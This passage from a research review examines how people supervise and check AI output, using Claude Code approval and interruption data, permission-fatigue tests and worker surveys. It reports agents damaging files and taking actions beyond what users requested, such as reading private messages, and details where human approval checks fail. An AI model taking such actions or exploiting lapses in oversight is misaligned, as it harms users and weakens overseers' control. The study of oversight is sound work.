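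This seems to conflict with the chat data, where established users are less directive than newcomers, but the studies measure different things. Someone who has used Claude for a year may still be a beginner at the task, and an expert can write a detailed instruction that keeps an agent working for a long time, then return with another.

It is hard to verify who made each decision. Anthropic checked some of its classifier's other labels against automatic records, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. But there is no automatic record of who made a decision. If Claude proposes three designs and the user picks one, either could reasonably get the credit. Anthropic also notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard. The gap between 70% and 20% is wide enough that it would remain even if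 many decisions were misattributed, but the exact figures are less certain. They also exclude sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code activity and in which people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual messages from consumer accounts as Asking, Doing or Expressing. In Asking messages the user wants information or advice, in Doing messages the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, and Expressing covers the rest. About 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work-related messages, 56% were Doing.

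That 56% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's automation share, because a Doing message can be part of a long collaboration. If a user asks for a cover letter and then requests nine changes, OpenAI's method could count ten Doing messages, while Anthropic's would count one conversation of task iteration. The OpenAI study also found that in about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied, so Doing doesn't always mean that the AI started from nothing.

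In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft labeled 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from 2024 by what the user wanted to achieve and, separately, by what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate a printer, while the AI's action is to teach someone to operate it. In 40% of conversations, the user's and the AI's work activities didn't overlap at all. Labeling both helps separate advice from finished work. Among Anthropic's five patterns, only learning makes that distinction, though Anthropic's newer classification of conversations by output also does. Microsoft's method doesn't show how many rounds a task took or who made the decisions.

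### Whether automated work is unchecked work

A high automation share doesn't mean that people use AI output without checking it, because chat logs don't show what people do with the output after the chat. Suppose a manager uploads a spreadsheet and asks Claude for a two-page memo on why shipping costs rose. Claude writes the memo in one reply, and the chat ends there. The conversation is directive, so it counts as automation. She then compares the memo's figures with the company's accounts, corrects two of them and rewrites the conclusion, but the chat log would be the same if she had forwarded the memo unread.

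Handa and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that users may edit a response outside the chat window, which adds human work that the log doesn't show. They say the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher than 57%. The opposite error is also possible. A colleague of the manager might spend 13 rounds on the tone and headings of a similar memo without opening the spreadsheet. His conversation would count as augmentation even though nobody had checked any of the numbers.

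The share of work that goes unchecked can be higher or lower than the automation share. Suppose 40 of 100 memos come from automated conversations and 60 from augmented ones. If people check 30 of the automated memos and 20 of the augmented ones, 50 memos go unchecked. If they check the same 30 automated memos and all of the augmented ones, only 10 go unchecked.

How people work with AI is still likely to be connected to how much they check its output. A user who asks for a change has usually read at least part of the output, while a conversation that ends after one reply gives no evidence either way. The data on who makes which decisions in Claude Code have a similar gap. A user who decides what counts as finished has set a standard for the work, but may never check whether the result meets it. Approvals and interruptions during a session are separate evidence, as is what Anthropic calls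 verified success, which depends on signs in the transcript such as passing tests.

The problem is most serious in the API, where automation is most common and Anthropic sees the least of what happens next. Some companies use the API to have Claude draft replies to business emails. Anthropic would have the same record whether an employee read every draft before it went out or the software sent each reply as soon as Claude had written it.

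## How people supervise AI agents while they run

Claude Code's logs record some of what people do while an agent works, such as approving or refusing actions, answering the agent's questions, and sometimes stopping it partway. Supervision here means this kind of involvement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight of agents into limits set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards, of which only the last checks the finished result.

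Checking only an agent's finished work can miss harm it did along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without either showing up in the code it delivers.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest study of supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from the first prompt to the last, and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from its API. A tool call is one action, such as running a program or sending a message. The API sample covers thousands of customers but doesn't include whole sessions.

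At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. If a session has four turns, which Anthropic later found to be typical, and each turn is equally likely to be interrupted, users would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions at the lower rate and 31% at the higher one.

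These curves don't necessarily show individuals changing their habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start, and people who quit after 30 sessions don't appear on the right-hand side of the chart. Anthropic adds that experienced users may just have eventually changed a default they disliked, and may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks.

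The study also measured how long Claude works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. It also doesn't measure whether the user was watching while Claude worked.

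Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users therefore may not catch twice as many errors as new users, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often.

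Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures aren't directly comparable with the customer data, which seem to show the opposite trend. The staff figures measure interventions per session in one workforce over time, while the customer figures measure interruptions per turn and compare users with different amounts of experience.

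### A second set of session logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a Stanford study whose logs outsiders can inspect, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish them, and compared the Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's results. The median turn was shorter than Anthropic's, at about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That rate stayed level over the months of the study, but new users were presumably joining throughout, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's finding about experience.

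The two studies differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Stanford logs, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Differences in users, tasks and what counts as a question could explain some of this. Relying on Claude's questions as a large part of supervision would be unwise until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs.

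Users objected after a turn had ended much more often than they interrupted one. About 46% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, according to labels assigned by a language model. The rate was about the same where the agent had written over 99% of the committed code. Those users noticed things they didn't like, so handing over nearly all the writing didn't make them passive. An objection after the turn can improve the next attempt, but it can't stop an action the agent has already taken.

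### How often a person is involved in API use

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, but 67% for complex ones, like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

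The logs don't record whether a person was present, so Claude inferred it from each tool call and the instructions and conversation that came before. This context can be misleading. If a company uses Claude to screen comments on its website, for example, every call contains something a human wrote, but nobody is directing the agent. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If it was wrong about one in ten of the calls it marked as involving a person, the 73% would fall to about 66%. Screening comments is also a fairly simple task, so such errors could inflate the 87% more than the 67%.

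Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds, though they leave out any approval in a customer's own software. The sample consists of individual calls, so an agent that makes 500 edits is 500 times as likely to appear in it as one that sends a single message. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. For these reasons, 73% isn't the share of agents or jobs that someone supervises. Involvement is also a much looser standard than approval of the particular action.

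### What people do with permission requests

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which explains why most new sessions would stop asking people to approve each action. If Anthropic counted requests the same way in both posts, refusals fell from 7% to 3%.

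Users are asked to approve only some of an agent's actions, because many have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that run programs on a computer. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. The user's settings allow 60 automatically, and the user accepts 39 of the other 40. The acceptance rate is 97.5%, but the user had a chance to refuse only 40% of the actions.

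People reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, a much higher rate than for single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they want a different design, while there is little to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests.

### Two readings of the pattern

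In February, Anthropic interpreted the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, supervision depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

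The other reading is that frequent approval becomes a habit. The software developer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. By August Anthropic was also saying that manual review "can become habitual". The company had a product decision to defend by then, but its February reading was convenient too, since it supported advice to policymakers not to require approval of every action. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* compares the 93% figure with the February study and finds the picture more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything.

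Both readings can be true of different people, or of one person on different days. They do lead to different expectations:

| | If people monitor actively | If approval is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests accepted | High, because most are harmless | High, because people click without reading |
| Refusals of dangerous requests as a session goes on | Stay level | Fall |
| Requests with serious consequences | Get a closer look | Get the same quick click |
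| People who approve most freely | Make up for it by watching and stepping in | Supervise less in other ways too |

The first row is why acceptance rates can't show how well people catch bad requests. Let *b* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *g* the acceptance rate for sound requests and *m* the acceptance rate for bad ones. The overall acceptance rate is then (1 − *b*)*g* + *bm*. Logs give the overall rate, but finding *m* requires someone to know in advance which requests are bad.

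*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were known to go beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed every action by hand approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the out-of-bounds ones, or about 73% overall. If only one action in a hundred had been out of bounds, the overall rate would have barely shown whether people were stopping bad requests. These participants, who stopped about 60% of them, would have approved 93.6% of all actions, while people who approved necessary actions at the same rate but stopped no bad ones would have approved 94.2%.

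A change in the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Acceptance could have risen from 93% to 97% because users stopped reading the requests, or because newer models make fewer requests that deserve refusal. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* draws the general distinction mathematically. With repeated exposure to a tool, people may defer to it more often, or they may defer as often as before but choose better when to do so.

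### Evidence beyond acceptance rates

The best evidence that people approve requests out of habit comes from a test Anthropic described in August. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a practice environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit would produce this drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, some of the drop may reflect which testers were still being tested. Real users may well be more careful, since the testers had no project of their own to lose, but they would have to be much more careful to provide dependable protection.

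More than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so habit can't be the whole explanation. Some requests are hard to judge even when read closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading the request more carefully would help little unless the user also opened the script.

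Surveys give some support to both sides. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents. By their own account, these people are selective about what they check. It is unclear whether their selectiveness works, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

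The interpretation that people are monitoring agents looks weakest in the last row of the table. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, while 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The researchers found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate in other ways. Those developers tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey relied on volunteers, and it measured habits rather than mistakes, since approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible.

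In the same survey, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent seems to be a good way to keep it on task, but it is a less convincing replacement for permission requests, which are mainly meant to stop harmful actions before they happen. A user has several minutes to notice that an agent is redesigning the wrong page, but may have only a second to stop it from deleting a database.

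Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations and leave them for others to test. Developers who watch the output may look less closely at permission requests, and scrutiny may fall as requests pile up during a session. Anthropic's experiment supports the second explanation. It provides little evidence about the first, because Anthropic changed only the wording of a request and nothing dangerous ever ran, so testers who relied on watching the agent's work had no harmful action to notice. A fair test of active monitoring would plant a harmful but reversible action in sessions where experienced users had turned the requests off, and record how many stopped the agent in time.

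## What usage logs show about checking, and what they cannot show

Approving an action or interrupting an agent affects work still under way. Usage logs also record what users type when they question a finished answer in the chat. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, counted this behaviour.

### Checks that users make in the conversation

The index uses a list of 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective work with AI. Only 11 of them are visible in a conversation. Anthropic (2026) had Claude label each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from the week of 20–26 January.

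Three of these behaviours come closest to checking. The table shows how often each occurred in all conversations, and in those with and without an artifact (a product such as a document, a piece of code or an app). Artifacts appeared in 12.3% of the sample.

| What the user does | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
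| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Identifies context the AI may be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21% | −5.2 |

One conversation can include all three behaviours, so adding up the percentages would count some conversations more than once. The share of conversations with at least one of the three is between 20.3%, if the behaviours overlap completely, and 44.8%, if they never overlap. Checking one date also counts the same as checking every number in a report.

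The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges. Someone who asks a question, takes the answer and leaves cannot check anything in the chat. If half of all conversations ended that way, the share with a visible fact-check would be about 4%, not 8.7%.

Two of the labels also depend on how well Claude performs. Users have less faulty reasoning to question when Claude reasons well, so the 15.8% could fall as models improve even if people read just as carefully. A user who supplies missing context may have just remembered a detail they left out of the request, which is closer to giving instructions than to checking.

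Logs probably also overrepresent checks that find an error. Suppose a user looks up ten figures from one of Claude's answers. She may return to the chat to ask for a correction if one is wrong, but she has no reason to write back if all ten are right, so a successful check would leave no record in the log.

### Why users question documents and code less often

Users checked facts 40% less often, in relative terms, when Claude produced an artifact. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because random variation in samples of this size would usually shift it by no more than about 1.4 percentage points. Users also questioned Claude's reasoning less often in conversations with artifacts. This is surprising because they refined its output in 94.1% of those conversations, compared with 84.5% of the others, and users generally questioned the reasoning far more often in conversations with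 refinement (17.9%, against 3.2% without it). If refinement were all that mattered, they would have questioned the reasoning in about 17% of conversations with artifacts, but they did so in 13%.

One of Anthropic's three explanations is that people treat a polished document or a working app as finished because it looks finished. To test this, researchers could show users the same text, randomly assigning each user to see it as either plain chat or a formatted document. If users questioned the formatted version less, its appearance would have to be the cause.

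Another explanation is that artifacts come from tasks where facts matter less. Factual accuracy matters less for a page layout, which has to look good and work, than for a legal analysis. Anthropic could test this with the classification of outputs in its June 2026 Economic Index. That report uses "artifact" much more broadly, for any main output including an explanation, and found one in 93% of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The newer labels apply whether the output is in the chat window or in a separate document, so researchers could compare reports in the chat window with reports in separate documents, and do the same for scripts. If the gap disappeared within each type of output, the mix of tasks would explain it.

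The remaining possibility is that people check artifacts outside the chat. If checks that happened only outside the chat were just 3.7 points more common for artifacts than for other answers, people would be checking both equally often. A gap that large seems quite likely for code, since most people who ask for a program presumably run it. Separate figures for code and documents would give some evidence, but only observing users after the chat, or asking them, would answer the question.

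All three could be true at once. The technology news site The Decoder nevertheless reported that the more polished AI output looks, the less often users check its accuracy. Anthropic compared conversations that had artifacts with conversations that didn't, which is not a measure of polish, because a rough script counts as an artifact and a well-written answer in the chat does not. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* more carefully describes the data as correlative, and it includes a question for teams about whether they really evaluate AI output in the conversation or afterwards.

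### Follow-up requests and adapted output

Other studies of logs use looser categories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about one-third of their requests. This figure combines requests for clarification, checking and revision, so "make this paragraph shorter" could count the same as "is the second step of this proof valid?" It is also a share of requests, while Anthropic's 8.7% is a share of conversations, which can each contain many requests.

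Within the same kind of scientific task, the scientists followed up more often when the request required more expertise. They may have been more careful with difficult material, or ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions may have been worse and needed more correction. Either would raise the follow-up rate, so the rate alone can't show which happened.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its logs through Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. Anthropic (2026) reports that one of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. People usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it verbatim. However, the researchers could study only what happened in the conversations. Someone who asks for three changes and then copies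 the final version into a report has adapted Claude's output but may not have checked any facts in it.

The outside groups also had trouble verifying their labels. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, so a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the error. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of AI conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's logs, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on the logs. The same problem applies to a label such as "checks facts", because people can express doubt in many ways.

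### Verified success in Claude Code

Programming sessions can contain better evidence about the result, because Claude Code can run tests and save changes. Anthropic's study of who makes the decisions in Claude Code also used a measure called verified success. One classifier uses the transcript to label the user's outcome as success, partial success or failure, leaving out sessions with no clear goal. Another looks for signs of success, such as passing tests, commits or pull requests that match the work, and explicit confirmation from the user. A session is a verified success if the first classifier labels it a success and the second finds at least one hard sign of success.

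By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or higher expertise. These figures allow for differences in the type and value of the work. Far more sessions were at least partly successful: 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the more expert groups.

None of the signs of verified success requires a person to have looked at the work, so a verified-success rate of 30% doesn't mean that people reviewed the results of 30% of sessions. Claude can run the tests and make the commit itself, and the user may never read the output. A user who types "perfect, thanks" may have spent an hour trying out the program or may have read only Claude's summary.

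Careful review can also leave no trace in the logs. Suppose one developer asks Claude to fix a bug and run the tests, then goes home without reviewing the work. Another reads every changed line, tries the program on a different computer, and closes the session without typing anything more. Only the first session would count as a verified success. Among large occupational groups, managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

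The difference between novices and experts may partly come from how Anthropic measures expertise. The rating is based partly on what users ask Claude to verify. Telling Claude to run the tests can therefore raise a user's expertise rating and also produce the passing tests that make the session count as a verified success.

The measure is still useful evidence about the code at the end of the session. But Anthropic says it can't measure what happens afterwards, including whether anyone uses the code or throws it away.

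### What happens outside the log

Some missing information makes checking look rarer than it is. Other gaps change what a researcher would be counting in the first place.

| What happens | What Anthropic's log contains | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects a draft in a word processor | The uncorrected draft | Checking looks too rare |
| The user tests the code on another system | The code, but not the test | Checking looks too rare |
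| A colleague reviews the output | Nothing about the review | Checking looks too rare |
| Nobody uses the output | The same output | Discarded work counts as unchecked work |
| A user returns to an old answer through another company's app | Separate API requests with no reliable link | A check may look like a new task |
| A user has ChatGPT write a draft and asks Claude about it | A request to look over a draft | AI's work may look like the user's own |

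The last case matters for the "validation" pattern in Anthropic's chat data, in which Claude checks the user's own work. If ChatGPT drafted that work, the user may be using Claude to check AI output, but neither company's log contains both the drafting and the checking.

Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. In its February study of agents, it writes that an agent that appears autonomous in API data "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". Anthropic also couldn't link API requests, see work done with other companies' models, tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or separate real work from tests of the AI. Its estimates of human involvement in API use therefore don't measure how often people check the results.

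The problem extends beyond companies that use the API. The AI Fluency Index does not measure 13 of its 24 behaviours because they happen outside the chat. Anthropic calls these behaviours "arguably some of the most consequential", and they include thinking about the consequences of sharing what the AI wrote.

### Four people with the same transcript

Suppose four people at different companies paste the same public table of fuel prices into Claude and type the same request for a one-page summary. Claude gives each of them the same summary, and they close the chat.

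Amir emails his summary to a client without reading it. Beth compares every number in hers with the table and corrects two. Carla gives hers to a colleague, who checks it against the table and approves it. Dan no longer needs his and deletes it. People check two of the four summaries, or two of the three that anyone uses.

An analyst who has only the four transcripts can't work out either figure. Any method of analysis must give identical transcripts the same label, whether a person or the best available model applies it. The label "checked" would be wrong about Amir and Dan, and "unchecked" would be wrong about Beth and Carla. A method that gives each page a 50% chance of having been checked would match the average here only by luck, because it would give the same answer if all four people had checked the page or if none of them had.

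The same argument applies to millions of conversations. If *p*ₜ is the share of conversations with transcript *t*, and *c*ₜ is the proportion of those in which someone checks the output, the overall checking rate is

*R* = Σ *p*ₜ*c*ₜ.

Usage logs provide *p*ₜ, but they provide *c*ₜ only when the check itself appears in the transcript. Collecting more conversations makes the estimate of *p*ₜ more precise but adds no information about what Amir and Beth did after closing the chat.

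Logs can therefore set a minimum for how often users check. If Claude labelled the conversations in the AI Fluency Index correctly, users checked facts in at least 8.7% of them. Without information from outside the logs, the true share could be anywhere from 8.7% to 100%.

### What linked surveys could add

A survey could supply the missing proportions by asking people soon after a particular conversation whether they used the output, what they compared it with, and whether they changed anything.

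Suppose usage logs show that users question Claude's output in 20% of conversations. A survey finds that people checked the output, in the chat or elsewhere, in 70% of those conversations and 40% of the rest. The estimate for all conversations is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%, or 46%. If the survey had mostly reached people who question Claude in the chat, its own average would have been too high, and this weighting would correct for that. It wouldn't correct for respondents who claim to have checked something they only skimmed, or for careful people being more willing to answer surveys.

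AI companies have begun to combine usage logs with surveys. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists whose messages it analysed, and about 45% said that the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits the value of AI, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, draws on 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models and a survey of over 600 scientists, who reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Neither result measures how often people check.

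Anthropic's Economic Index Survey is well placed to measure the rate of checking because it already links people's answers to a sample of their sessions. The topics Anthropic (2026) listed when it announced the survey include the tasks people hand off, productivity, hiring and expectations for the future, but not checking. The first results, published in June, don't include a figure for it either. They show that 69% of respondents believe AI has improved the quality of their work, but not how they judged this. Anthropic invites a new random group of users each month, so asking them whether they checked the last output they used could show within a few months whether the answers were changing.

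## What workers say about checking AI output

Researchers can ask workers about checks that usage logs miss, such as opening a contract or redoing a sum by hand. Depending on the survey, nearly nine in ten people say they verify AI output before relying on it, a third of workers say they rarely review it, or two-thirds say they have relied on it without evaluating it. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions, and all three findings could be true of the same workforce.

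### The Melbourne–KPMG study

The two-thirds figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Over 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

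The researchers asked employees who use AI "At your work, how often have you…" and listed behaviours, including "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". For that item, 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The published figure of 66% is the share who didn't answer "never". The question has no time limit, so one lapse a year earlier would count. Since 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, 66% of users is about 48% of all employees.

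The study's other well-known figure, that 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, also includes everyone who didn't answer "never". It doesn't show how many of those mistakes came from skipping a check, because people can check a document and still miss an error.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often employees engage critically with AI in five ways, including verifying the accuracy of output before using it and thinking about the ethics of using AI-generated content. Across the five, 48% of answers were "most of the time" or "always", 47% were "rarely" or "sometimes", and 5% were "never". The same survey could therefore be cited to show that two-thirds of employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it, or that nearly all of them engage with it critically at least occasionally.

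Workers' answers differ a good deal between countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 country summaries report that 57% in Australia and 51% in New Zealand had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Australians were still slightly more likely than the global average to have made mistakes because of AI (59%), while New Zealanders were less likely (46%). The higher Australian figure is weak evidence that Australians check badly, because people who evaluate AI output more often also discover more of the mistakes they have made with it, and some may be more willing to admit them.

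### "Ever", "usually" and "always"

*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Melbourne Business School's own press release, already omits the word "ever". It states that many employees "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)", which makes this sound like their normal practice. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job*, went further for Euronews and reported that most employees "admit they don't fact-check its results before using it at work". The survey question can't support that claim, because a worker who checks 95% of AI outputs has still relied on unchecked output and should report having done so.

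The table shows how far apart the answers can be. Both cases assume 100 workers who each use 20 AI outputs, and 34 of the workers check everything. The other 66 each leave one output unchecked in the first case and check nothing in the second.

| Measure | 66 workers skip one check each | 66 workers never check |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever relied on unchecked output | 66% | 66% |
| Usually check | 100% | 34% |
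| Always check | 34% | 34% |
| Share of outputs checked | 96.7% | 34% |

Asking workers whether they "ever" or "always" check AI output gives the same result in both cases. Only asking whether they "usually" check, or counting the outputs they checked, distinguishes a careful workforce from a careless one.

"Ever" questions also make heavy users look worse. If every worker had a 95% chance of checking each output, independently of the others, the share who had left at least one unchecked after *n* outputs would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 66% after 21 outputs (about a month at one per working day) and over 99% after 100. Occasional lapses can't fully explain the Melbourne result, since 42% said they leave output unchecked at least sometimes. But "sometimes" has no fixed meaning, and a person who skips one check in ten could reasonably choose it.

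Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report complacent or inappropriate use, a category that includes relying on unevaluated output (63% versus 46%). They were also more likely to report engaging critically most of the time or always (53% versus 40%). Trained staff may well check a larger share of their AI output and still accumulate more lapses if they use AI more. Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people use AI, but their scale stops at "multiple times a day", which could mean three times or fifty.

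### How confidence relates to checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked instead about particular pieces of work. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, they recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, ideally one where AI created something, one where it supplied information and one where it gave advice. After the researchers discarded vague or duplicate answers, 936 examples remained.

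For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and explained their answer. They said yes for 555 examples, or 59%. The researchers defined critical thinking broadly, so this isn't a checking rate. In describing what they had done, 114 of the 319 participants mentioned comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned looking up the references AI had given. But 30 described improving their prompts, and 45 described changing the style of the result. One example counted as critical thinking came from a teacher who noticed that an AI picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers and asked for another.

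The way the researchers collected examples could also have made the 59% too high or too low. Before answering, participants read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of a code snippet. This helped them recognize it in their own work, but may also have suggested what a good answer was. Participants also chose which tasks to describe, and a task that needed careful work is probably easier to remember than a routine email.

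The study's main contribution is its comparison of tasks. Participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do each task without AI, in AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate AI's output. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a "yes" while the others stay fixed. The model also accounted for some participants being more inclined than others to say yes.

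| Factor | Coefficient | Change in the odds of critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of confidence in AI | −0.69 | Down by about 50% |
| One more point of confidence in doing the task oneself | 0.26 | Up by about 30% |
| One more point of confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | Up by about 36% |
| A stronger general tendency to reflect on work (by one standard deviation) | 0.52 | Up by about 68% |

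The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so halving the odds doesn't halve the chance. If someone has a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in AI would lower that chance to about 42%.

Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that the effect of confidence depends on what people are confident about. That fits the numbers, although "effect" may be too strong a word, because Lee and colleagues didn't change anyone's confidence and some tasks are easier for AI than others. If AI is reliable at fixing grammar, a sensible person will trust it more for that task and spend less time checking. The negative coefficient could come partly from people putting their effort where it is needed.

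Participants' explanations give some support to this. Of the participants, 116 said they thought critically to avoid harmful consequences, including a pharmacist who could have been suspended over errors in her training records. Another 55 said they had skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) nevertheless cites the survey, among other research, for the view that users "often disengage precisely when such oversight is most needed". Lee and colleagues can't show that, because their survey didn't record which outputs contained errors.

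Other reasons for not thinking critically are more worrying. Eighty-three participants cited trust in AI or reliance on it, and some of them believed that AI's information was always true. Forty-four cited lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota to meet. Fifty-eight described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. A few people left checking to someone else. One wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT and didn't verify them because another part of the team handled that. If a survey's only question were whether the respondent had checked the output, those pages would count as unchecked.

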